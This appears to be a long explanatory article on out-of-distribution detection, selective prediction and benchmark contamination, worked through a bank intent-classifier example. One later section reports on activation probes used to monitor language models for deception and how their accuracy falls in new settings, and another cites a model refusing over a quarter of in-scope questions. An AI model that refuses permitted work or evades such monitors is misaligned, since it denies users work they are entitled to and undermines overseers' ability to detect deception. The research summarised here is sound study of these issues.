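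The other background pairs in that study follow the same pattern. Confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58 on the six pairs where accuracy changed by less than 5 points, and 0.77 on the six where it fell by 5 points or more. Perplexity's AUROC depended much less on the change in accuracy, averaging 0.85 on the first group and 0.90 on the second.

Perplexity separated the two sets almost perfectly, so a system that used it to reject unfamiliar text could reject nearly all the Yelp reviews, even though the classifier would have labelled 94% of them correctly. Arora, Huang and He suggest that for shifts like this it may be better to work on adapting the model to the new source than on detecting the shift.

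A low AUROC doesn't prove that the confidence is justified, though. A classifier that was equally confident on both sources but often wrong on the new one would get the same score. Measuring accuracy on the new source distinguishes the two cases, but it requires labels.

### Why a classifier may not notice a new class

If confidence is a poor guide to where a text comes from, a better anomaly score might seem to be the answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, gives a four-step argument for why no score taken from an ordinary classifier can fully solve the problem:

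1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart.
2. It therefore has no reason to learn features that distinguish those classes from everything else.
3. An input from a new class may share the features that the classifier did learn. Its embedding then lies among the familiar ones, and measures of distance can't pick it out.
4. Confidence measures uncertainty about which listed label to choose, which is different from uncertainty about whether any of them applies. A familiar input can be ambiguous, and an unfamiliar one can match a listed class strongly.

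Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with images. They trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Nothing in its training required it to tell dogs from cats, and its embeddings of the two overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance (0.5). Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks.

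Ambiguous familiar images cause the opposite error. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, show objects from several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be uncertain about them. When the familiar set consisted entirely of such photographs, the AUROC for distinguishing them from images of new classes was only about 0.6.

Using the embeddings better improves detection, but only if the developer knows what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

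Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar limitation. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised that bottles and cans belonged to neither class, but failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They also tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain on a set of unrelated examples. This improved detection of most new classes but made generalisation worse, lowering accuracy by over 10% on altered images of the original classes.

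The experiments show that these failures happen, but not how much of the error is unavoidable. To estimate the unavoidable error, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar images and treated its remaining error as unavoidable. This was still over 5% for the largest model they tested. A more flexible classifier might separate the same embeddings better, so the unavoidable error could be lower.

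### Does the argument apply to pretrained text models?

The argument's second step is weaker for language because a pretrained encoder learns its features from general text as well as from training to tell the bank's intents apart. Uppaal and colleagues found that their RoBERTa model could recognise text from other sources without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on the listed classes made it much better at detecting new classes from the same source. Features that separate listed classes can therefore also help separate unlisted ones, although the argument gives no reason to rely on this.

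Li, Lu and colleagues agree that broad pretraining helps. In their image tests, detection improved sharply when the pretraining data included the collection that the "unfamiliar" images came from. Large text models may benefit in the same way, since they were probably trained on text about most subjects that bank customers raise. But some errors remain. The fine-tuned RoBERTa that classified questions about bills as balance requests had presumably been pretrained on plenty of text about bills.

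Their own text experiment gives mixed support. They used BART, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the inference dataset MNLI. For each of four scores based on the classifier's outputs, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of MNLI pairs. These thresholds also accepted 95 to 96% of SNLI pairs and 83 to 88% of QNLI pairs. The scores separated SNLI from MNLI no better than random guessing, but accepting most SNLI pairs may be the right decision. SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI, and in the study by Arora, Huang and He, a RoBERTa classifier trained on MNLI was 80.4% accurate on SNLI, compared with 84.8% on MNLI. QNLI is better evidence because its task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and MNLI's labels don't fit that task.

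A language model trained on the familiar text avoids the problem of learning only class differences, but perplexity has a limitation of its own. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text x comes from elsewhere rises with the ratio

p(x | elsewhere) / p(x | familiar source).

Perplexity reflects only the denominator, which is the text's probability under the familiar source. That probability is low both for a rare but legitimate request and for a request that belongs somewhere else. The ratio that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use also includes an approximate numerator, using the language model before fine-tuning to represent text from elsewhere.

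The argument also applies less directly to a large language model that receives the list of intents in a prompt and may answer "none of these", because it wasn't trained only to tell those intents apart.

### Measuring the errors that get through

An alternative is to test directly how well a system avoids wrong answers. In selective prediction, the system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, for example by passing the message to staff. Two numbers describe the result at each threshold:

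coverage = messages answered / all messages

risk = wrong answers given / messages answered

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

Suppose the bank tests its assistant on four app messages and four emails, all with listed intents.

| Confidence | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | App | Right |
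| 0.97 | Email | Right |
| 0.95 | App | Right |
| 0.90 | App | Right |
| 0.70 | Email | Right |
| 0.60 | App | Wrong |
| 0.55 | Email | Right |
| 0.50 | Email | Wrong |

Confidence detects emails with an AUROC of 0.75, while a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1. Suppose the bank uses the perfect detector to decide what to answer, so the assistant answers all the app messages before any email. Within each source, it answers the messages with the highest confidence first. The next table compares the risk under the two detectors.

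| Coverage | Risk, most confident first | Risk, app messages first |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% to 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 62.5% | 0% | 20% |
| 75% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 87.5% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Average over the eight steps | 7.0% | 12.6% |

The perfect email detector is worse at preventing errors. At 50% coverage, it rejects four emails, three of which the assistant would have answered correctly, and accepts an app message that the assistant gets wrong. The average in the last row is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better.

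### What changes when errors are the target

Jaeger and colleagues propose AURC as the main measure for any method meant to catch a classifier's mistakes. They point out that most papers on OOD detection give this as their purpose but then test whether a method can recognise data from another source.

They also explain why an AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones isn't enough. Some methods change the classifier itself, and a method that makes it worse may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises this AUROC. AURC counts those extra errors against the method. For example, a method called ConfidNet had originally appeared better than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages confidence over random variations of the network. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and in the new comparison Monte Carlo dropout had the lower (better) AURC on both datasets involved.

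Jaeger and colleagues compared methods on six image datasets, under changes ranging from blurred pictures to new classes. No method from the literature beat simple confidence-based scores across the whole range. Methods designed for OOD detection did best mainly on new classes that were very different from the training data.

For the same type of pretrained network, the better score depended on the kind of unfamiliar input. On new varieties of known classes, such as an unfamiliar breed of a known animal, confidence had an AURC of 10.5% and Mahalanobis distance had 15.9% (lower is better). In a test with unrelated new classes, confidence had 25.5% and Mahalanobis distance had 22.2%. These results are for images, so they don't settle which score is best for text.

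The study also found that rounding can affect any test of confidence. When a classifier's confidences are very high, 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of them to exactly 1, so those inputs can no longer be ranked. On one dataset, switching to 64-bit arithmetic without changing the classifier raised the AUROC for separating right and wrong answers from 0.86 to 0.95.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), a group that includes several of the same researchers, argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. In a test of eight messages, an error on the message the model is most confident about adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8 = 2.72 to the sum of the risks, about 22 times as much as the 1/8 added by an error on the one it is least confident about. They propose dividing the number of wrong answers by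 the total number of messages instead of the number answered, which reduces that ratio to 8. This change substantially altered the ranking of methods on five of six datasets, so small differences in AURC are weak grounds for choosing a method.

### Selective question answering under shift

Text experiments also show that detecting whether a question comes from an unfamiliar source is a poor way to avoid errors. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and one of five other question-answering datasets. BERT answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, 40 to 48% on four of the other datasets and 18% on the fifth. Refusing every question from the other datasets would have lost many right answers.

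Answering every unfamiliar question would be just as unwise, because the same confidence corresponded to different accuracy on different datasets. At a confidence of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other datasets.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a small model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. Its inputs were the lengths of the passage and the answer, and BERT's five highest probabilities. Its training examples came from SQuAD and one other dataset, which was always different from the unfamiliar dataset used in the test. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on the same examples and inputs to predict whether a question came from SQuAD. The table shows the share of questions that each method could answer while keeping 80% of its answers correct.

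| How the system decides what to answer | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predicted source of the question | 37.9% |
| BERT's confidence | 48.2% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 74.9% |

The source detector and the last calibrator differed only in what they were trained to predict, so the calibrator's 18-point gain in coverage comes from predicting errors instead of sources.

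In a broader study, *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) tested BERT on 17 datasets and found that no such method consistently and considerably beat plain confidence. On OOD data the improvements were negligible, and on adversarial data every method did worse than confidence. Part of the disagreement with Kamath and colleagues probably comes from the test data. Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on familiar data and evaluated familiar and unfamiliar datasets separately. Kamath and colleagues found that their calibrator also gained almost nothing when the test data came from a single source. It helped most when familiar and unfamiliar questions were mixed, as they would be in use.

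More recent work with a larger model shows that a learned rule is hard to transfer to a new source. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a selector to judge Qwen3-14B's answers to factual questions. On TriviaQA, the source of its training data, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% compared with the model's own calibrated confidence, and cut the error rate among the answers given from 23.0% to 14.5%.

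They then applied the selector, unadjusted, to another factual question set, NQ-Open. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did (AUROC 0.787 against 0.648). But at a threshold meant to release only answers with at least a 65% chance of being right, only 54% of the released answers were right. Under a scoring rule that penalised mistakes, the selector did worse than a system that never answered. Some of the answers counted as mistakes were correct, but automatic grading had marked them wrong because of their form. After people corrected part of the grading, the selector's score was close to that of never answering, and the difference was within the margin of error. A selector can therefore rank answers well on a new source and still release too many wrong ones if its threshold was set on the old source.

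### Requests with no right answer

The case against detection is weakest for requests that match no listed intent. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines OOD detection as finding inputs whose true label is not among the training labels. Under this definition, the Yelp reviews are not OOD, since "positive" and "negative" still apply to them. The message about the swallowed card has no correct intent on the list, so recognising it as unlisted is the same task as preventing an error.

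Jaeger and colleagues accept this and count every input from a new class as a failure. When they test on new classes, they also leave out familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Otherwise, the usual detection protocol would penalize a method for flagging those errors, and AURC would reward it for a skill this test isn't meant to measure.

Avoiding ordinary errors and recognising unanswerable inputs can require different methods. Kamath and colleagues tested their confidence and calibrator scores on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. Even with the best threshold for that dataset, the two methods reached only 53.1% and 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for a baseline that always makes the same choice. The unanswerable questions look much like the answerable ones, and the underlying model had seen no unanswerable questions in training.

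When unlisted requests are rare, a single risk figure can also hide a complete failure to detect them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are unlisted and the assistant answers 94% of the rest correctly. If it answers every message, its risk is 6.9%. Flagging every unlisted request and nothing else would lower that only to 6.0%. The bank therefore needs to report recall on unlisted requests separately from the risk on listed ones.

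The two problems may also need different responses. When the assistant can't tell which of two listed intents a message expresses, it can ask the customer which one they meant. For the swallowed card, neither choice would help, so the message should go to a member of staff.

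## What counts as out-of-distribution for a large language model?

Whether a text is OOD depends on the model's training data. These data are easy to check for a classifier that learned its task from 10,000 labelled messages. A large language model, however, learns in several stages, first from a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and then from example instructions, human preferences and problems with checkable answers. Most developers don't publish these data, so outsiders can rarely prove that a text is new to the model.

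In a held-out-class test, evaluators can remove an intent from the labelled examples but not from the pretraining data, which probably include many complaints about cash machines that kept a card. This is presumably why Claude Haiku 4.5 could classify CLINC150 intents without any examples. In a cross-dataset test, the "new" source may be a public dataset whose texts and labels are on the web, as BANKING77's have been since 2020. Pretraining on such data may partly explain why prompted models lead on BOSS's public test sets. A prompted model also has no training classes, so only the list in its prompt separates known requests from unknown ones.

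General knowledge about swallowed cards gained from this exposure also helps with real customers, so a test should give credit for it. Memorised answers to test questions don't help customers, and they can distort a robustness score in either direction. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on the original source and 80% on a new one. If memorised answers add 6 points on the new source, the drop shrinks from 10 points to 4. If they add 6 points on the original source instead, the drop grows to 16.

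### How much test data is in the training data?

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They covered all the data from the later training stages and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 GB in total.

They looked for exact duplicates, which repeat a test item word for word, and semantic duplicates, which are worded differently but contain everything a model needs to solve it. They used embeddings to find the training texts closest to each test item, then had a language model judge whether these were duplicates.

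At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the data for one of Olmo's later training stages. Olmo's developers have since corrected this. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces.

The figures for semantic duplicates could be too high or too low. The judge examined at least 100 candidates per problem, and in a manual check it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, if the errors were independent, 100 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false match 99.7% of the time. A stronger model rechecked the matches, which should have removed many of these errors. But the search left out 99% of the pretraining data, so it must have missed some duplicates.

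Developers usually clean their training data by searching for strings of characters or words that also occur in test items. This catches few semantic duplicates. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied published cleaning methods to the pairs they had found, no single method removed more than 6.5%. Together, the methods removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

To measure the effect on scores, they fine-tuned models on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items and tested them on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When they used 4 semantic duplicates per 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on the half that was not duplicated still rose by 10 to 11 points for Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. They had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's actual training data, so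 this result doesn't show how inflated published MuSR scores are. The effect varied between benchmarks.

The gain on the other half shows that training on some of a benchmark's items can improve a model's answers to the rest, which is a problem for any test that relies on leaving items out. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, which suggests that the models had learned the style of one benchmark rather than a general skill. This comparison is weak for MuSR because the related benchmark was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing gives about 24%. The study covers only reasoning and programming, so it doesn't show how contaminated BANKING77 or CLINC150 are.

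### Choosing another reference

Researchers who test large language models use "in-distribution" in at least four senses.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text in the experiment | What the score is for |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining corpus | Text from sources outside it | Recognising unusual text |
| Requests covered by the prompt or the fine-tuning data | Any other request | Rejecting unsupported requests |
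| Ordinary safe prompts | Harmful prompts | Blocking harmful use |
| The training set of a small classifier inside the model | The same behaviour in new settings | Recognising the behaviour |

A message can be familiar in one sense and unfamiliar in another. For example, a history question sent to the bank's assistant is ordinary, safe text, but it is outside the assistant's list.

### The pretraining corpus as familiar text

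*AP-OOD* includes an experiment with Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The experiment treats text from the Pile as in-distribution and text from five other sources as out-of-distribution.

Many detectors average the embeddings of all the words in a text, which can hide what is unusual about it. Suppose every text has two words. In familiar texts, one word has an embedding near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, the embeddings are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text have an average near (0, 0), so the average can't separate them. The AP-OOD detector learns a set of directions. For each direction, it calculates a weighted average that gives more weight to words whose embeddings point that way, and compares this with the same kind of average over the training texts. In the direction of (1, 1), the weighted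 average can separate the two kinds of text because only familiar texts have a word with an embedding near (1, 1).

The table compares this detector with perplexity. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar texts that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity: AUROC | Perplexity: missed | AP-OOD: AUROC | AP-OOD: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
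| Posts from the forum 4chan | 0.651 | 73% | 0.880 | 88% |
| Companies' annual reports | 0.483 | 87% | 0.681 | 91% |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.895 | 69% | 0.918 | 40% |
| Clinical records | 0.859 | 65% | 0.864 | 57% |
| Tweets | 0.992 | 3% | 0.991 | 2% |
| Average | 0.776 | 59% | 0.867 | 56% |

The average AUROC rises by 0.09, but the share of texts missed falls by only about 3 percentage points. About 94% of the AUROC gain comes from 4chan posts and annual reports, the two sources on which the new detector misses more texts than perplexity does. A developer who needs a threshold that rarely rejects familiar text would gain nothing on those two sources.

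A high AUROC here shows that a source differs from the Pile as a whole, but the Pile may still contain similar text, and the model may still handle the source well. Pythia-160M is also very small by current standards. The paper lists obstacles to applying the method to large models: their training data are often secret, the data are so broad that little text is clearly outside them, and training in several phases makes it unclear which data should count as normal.

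### The list in the prompt

Classes listed in a prompt can take the place of training classes. The prompts in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) list the possible intents, define a label for messages that fit none of them, and then give the message to classify. In *Agentic Clustering*, language models write the list of classes from samples of the texts, and GPT-5-mini then assigns each text to a listed class or to "none".

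A model that answers with a label gives evaluators no anomaly score to rank, so they usually report recall and precision instead of AUROC. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) reports recall and precision on 6,492 real messages from a working dialogue system with 42 intents. A small classifier proposed three intents for each message, and Llama 3.1-8B chose one of them or "out of scope".

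Without fine-tuning, Llama recognised only 40.3% of the out-of-scope messages. Zaera and colleagues then fine-tuned it on five messages per intent. Each message appeared twice, once with the classifier's three proposals and the correct intent as the answer, and once with three wrong intents and "out of scope" as the answer. The training therefore needed no real out-of-scope messages. Recall rose to 69.8%, and accuracy on supported messages rose from 76.8% to 85.6%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so about half the flags were still false alarms. The small classifier may have caused some of these, because "out of scope" is a reasonable answer when the right intent is not among its three proposals.

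An assistant's instructions can also describe its purpose instead of listing intents. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote such instructions for 21 specialised assistants and tested 20 open-weight models in these roles. The off-topic requests were 3,351 exam questions from the public MMLU collection. In a harder version, a language model reworded each question to resemble a normal request to the assistant while keeping its meaning. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of in-scope questions accepted and the average of the refusal rates for the original and reworded off-topic questions.

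| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |

Mistral has the best combined score of the three, but it refuses more than a quarter of legitimate questions. A bank would probably prefer Qwen, unless it expected many users to disguise their requests. The results also depend on the exact prompt. Lei and colleagues report that adding a reminder of the instructions to Llama-3.3's prompt substantially increased refusals.

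MMLU questions are familiar to these models, which have probably seen many of them in training. The models fail because they answer questions they were supposed to refuse, so no measure of how unusual a question is would determine whether they should refuse it.

AUROC is available again if developers take a score from inside the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, left Llama-2-7B unchanged and tested it on BANKING77 with 38 intents known and 39 unknown. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.47, far below the 0.84 to 0.86 that BERT classifiers reached in earlier held-out-class tests. The likely reason is that an unchanged language model's confidence concerns the next word, not the choice between intents. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.67. (The paper also gives 0.42 for energy, but its figures for energy and cosine distance on this dataset are identical to four decimal places, so one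 row may be a copying error.)

A linear classifier that used the embeddings from one well-chosen layer reached an AUROC of 0.96. Unlike the other scoring methods, it learned from labelled examples of unfamiliar messages, possibly with some of the same intents as the test messages. The result shows that the embeddings contain the information needed to separate familiar from unfamiliar messages, but not that a developer could extract that information without knowing what to reject.

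Li and colleagues set the threshold using only familiar messages. With a 5% target and M messages, the expected false alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/(M + 1), or 6% with 99 messages. This guarantee holds only if later familiar messages come from the same source, and it doesn't cover how many unfamiliar messages are caught.

### Ordinary safe use

*Trust The Typical* treats harmful prompts as anomalies relative to about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public instruction datasets. Three encoders embed each prompt, and four measures per encoder describe how closely a new prompt's neighbourhood overlaps with that of the harmless prompts. A statistical model fitted only to the harmless prompts turns these 12 numbers into an anomaly score.

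On OffensEval, a set of tweets, the better of two versions of the detector had an AUROC of 0.994. At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive tweets, it flagged only 2.0% of safe prompts. But the safe prompts were instructions to a chatbot, so a detector that could only distinguish tweets from instructions would also have scored well. Comparing offensive tweets with inoffensive ones would better test whether the detector recognises harm.

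The results are worse when safe and harmful texts are similar. On XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share much of their wording, the two versions had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.68. On OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that look risky, they flagged 22% and 25% of safe prompts at 95% recall. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise harmful content, flagged 15%.

The paper also reports a test on pairs of chatbot answers from the HH-RLHF dataset, where the answer people preferred was labelled safe and the other harmful. No method did much better than chance, which the paper attributes to many preferred answers also containing profanity. People can also prefer one answer when neither is harmful, so this result is weak evidence of how well the methods recognise harm.

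*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses a stricter protocol for classifiers that learn from examples of malicious prompts. It trains a classifier on all the datasets in a collection except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. A classifier that has learned to recognise particular datasets instead of attacks should do worse under this protocol than in an ordinary test that mixes all the datasets.

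### Classifiers that use the model's activations

An activation classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Developers hope to use probes to monitor models for behaviour such as deception. Here the familiar data are the probe's own training set, and AUROC measures how well the probe ranks examples with the behaviour above examples without it. The experiment is therefore a cross-dataset test that uses AUROC instead of accuracy. It doesn't measure whether the probe detects that a setting is new.

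Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B for each of three behaviours. For deception, each pair of training examples showed an assistant beginning to state the same fact, and differed only in whether the instructions told it to be honest or deceptive. The probes took only activations from the assistant's words as input, so they couldn't get the label directly from the instructions. The table shows the best probe in each setting.

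| Behaviour | Test on the training source | New setting | AUROC in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | AI Liar: same answer, different background | 0.992 |
| Deception | 1.000 | Roleplaying: honest and deceptive answers differ | 0.706 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.996 | Real conversations instead of synthetic messages | 0.774 |
| Agreeing with a user's false claim | 0.976 | Arithmetic instead of general facts | 0.879 |

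The drop was small where the new examples kept the format of the training data and large where they didn't. Someone who tested the deception probes only on AI Liar, which has just 54 examples, would have concluded that they transfer almost perfectly.

The AUROC of 0.879 for agreeing with false claims may also overstate how well the probe detects that behaviour. In the training data, 29% of the examples without the behaviour were replies that agreed with a *true* claim. On this mix, a probe that detected only agreement would rank 71% of the pairs correctly and tie on 29%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29 / 2 = 0.855. If the arithmetic test has a similar mix, the best probe did only slightly better than 0.855. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this shortcut.

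Earlier probes on models with 70 billion parameters did better, reaching 0.964 on Roleplaying and about 0.96 on the real conversations. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible reason. However, one study they cite found that the same probe improved only from 0.887 to 0.916 between models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so size alone may not explain gaps of 0.2 or more. A probe used as a monitor would also need good recall at a low false alarm rate, such as 1%, in the new setting.

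### How to test on text the model has not seen

Controlled pretraining gives the clearest evidence about contamination. Researchers train models on corpora that differ only in whether they contain the test data, then compare the scores. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews several such experiments. One found that contamination raised scores more for larger models and for models trained on the test data more times. In another, adding test translations to the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters inflated their translation scores, especially for the larger model and for languages with little training text.

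Training models from scratch is expensive, and researchers can't use the results to correct the scores of a commercial model whose training data is secret. Spiesberger and colleagues argue for strictly separating training and test data, using an open corpus so that outsiders can verify the separation. They say nobody has yet tried this with language models.

Evaluators can test any model on data written after its training data. For OffTopicEval, Lei and colleagues had GPT-5 write new in-scope questions and kept only those that all three annotators judged to be in scope. But new wording does little to offset a model's earlier training on problems in the same format. If training on half of MuSR's problems helps just as much with the other half, it will probably also help with new problems of the same kind. A new test should therefore also change the source or format, although this makes its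 scores harder to compare with those from older tests. Questions written by a language model may also be easier for other models than questions from customers. Once the test is public, later models may train on it.

Private tests stay unseen by models for longer than public ones. Zaera and colleagues used messages from their own company's system, so the messages are unlikely to be in Llama's training data. But outsiders can't check the labels or repeat the test with another model. Testing a commercial model also means sending the messages to its provider, which could train later models on them unless the contract forbids it.

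A private test is the most practical choice for the bank. The bank can collect messages that arrived after the model's release, have staff label them using the current list of intents, and keep those that fit none of the intents as a separate group. The model may well have learned about swallowed cards elsewhere, but it can't have memorised these messages or their labels.
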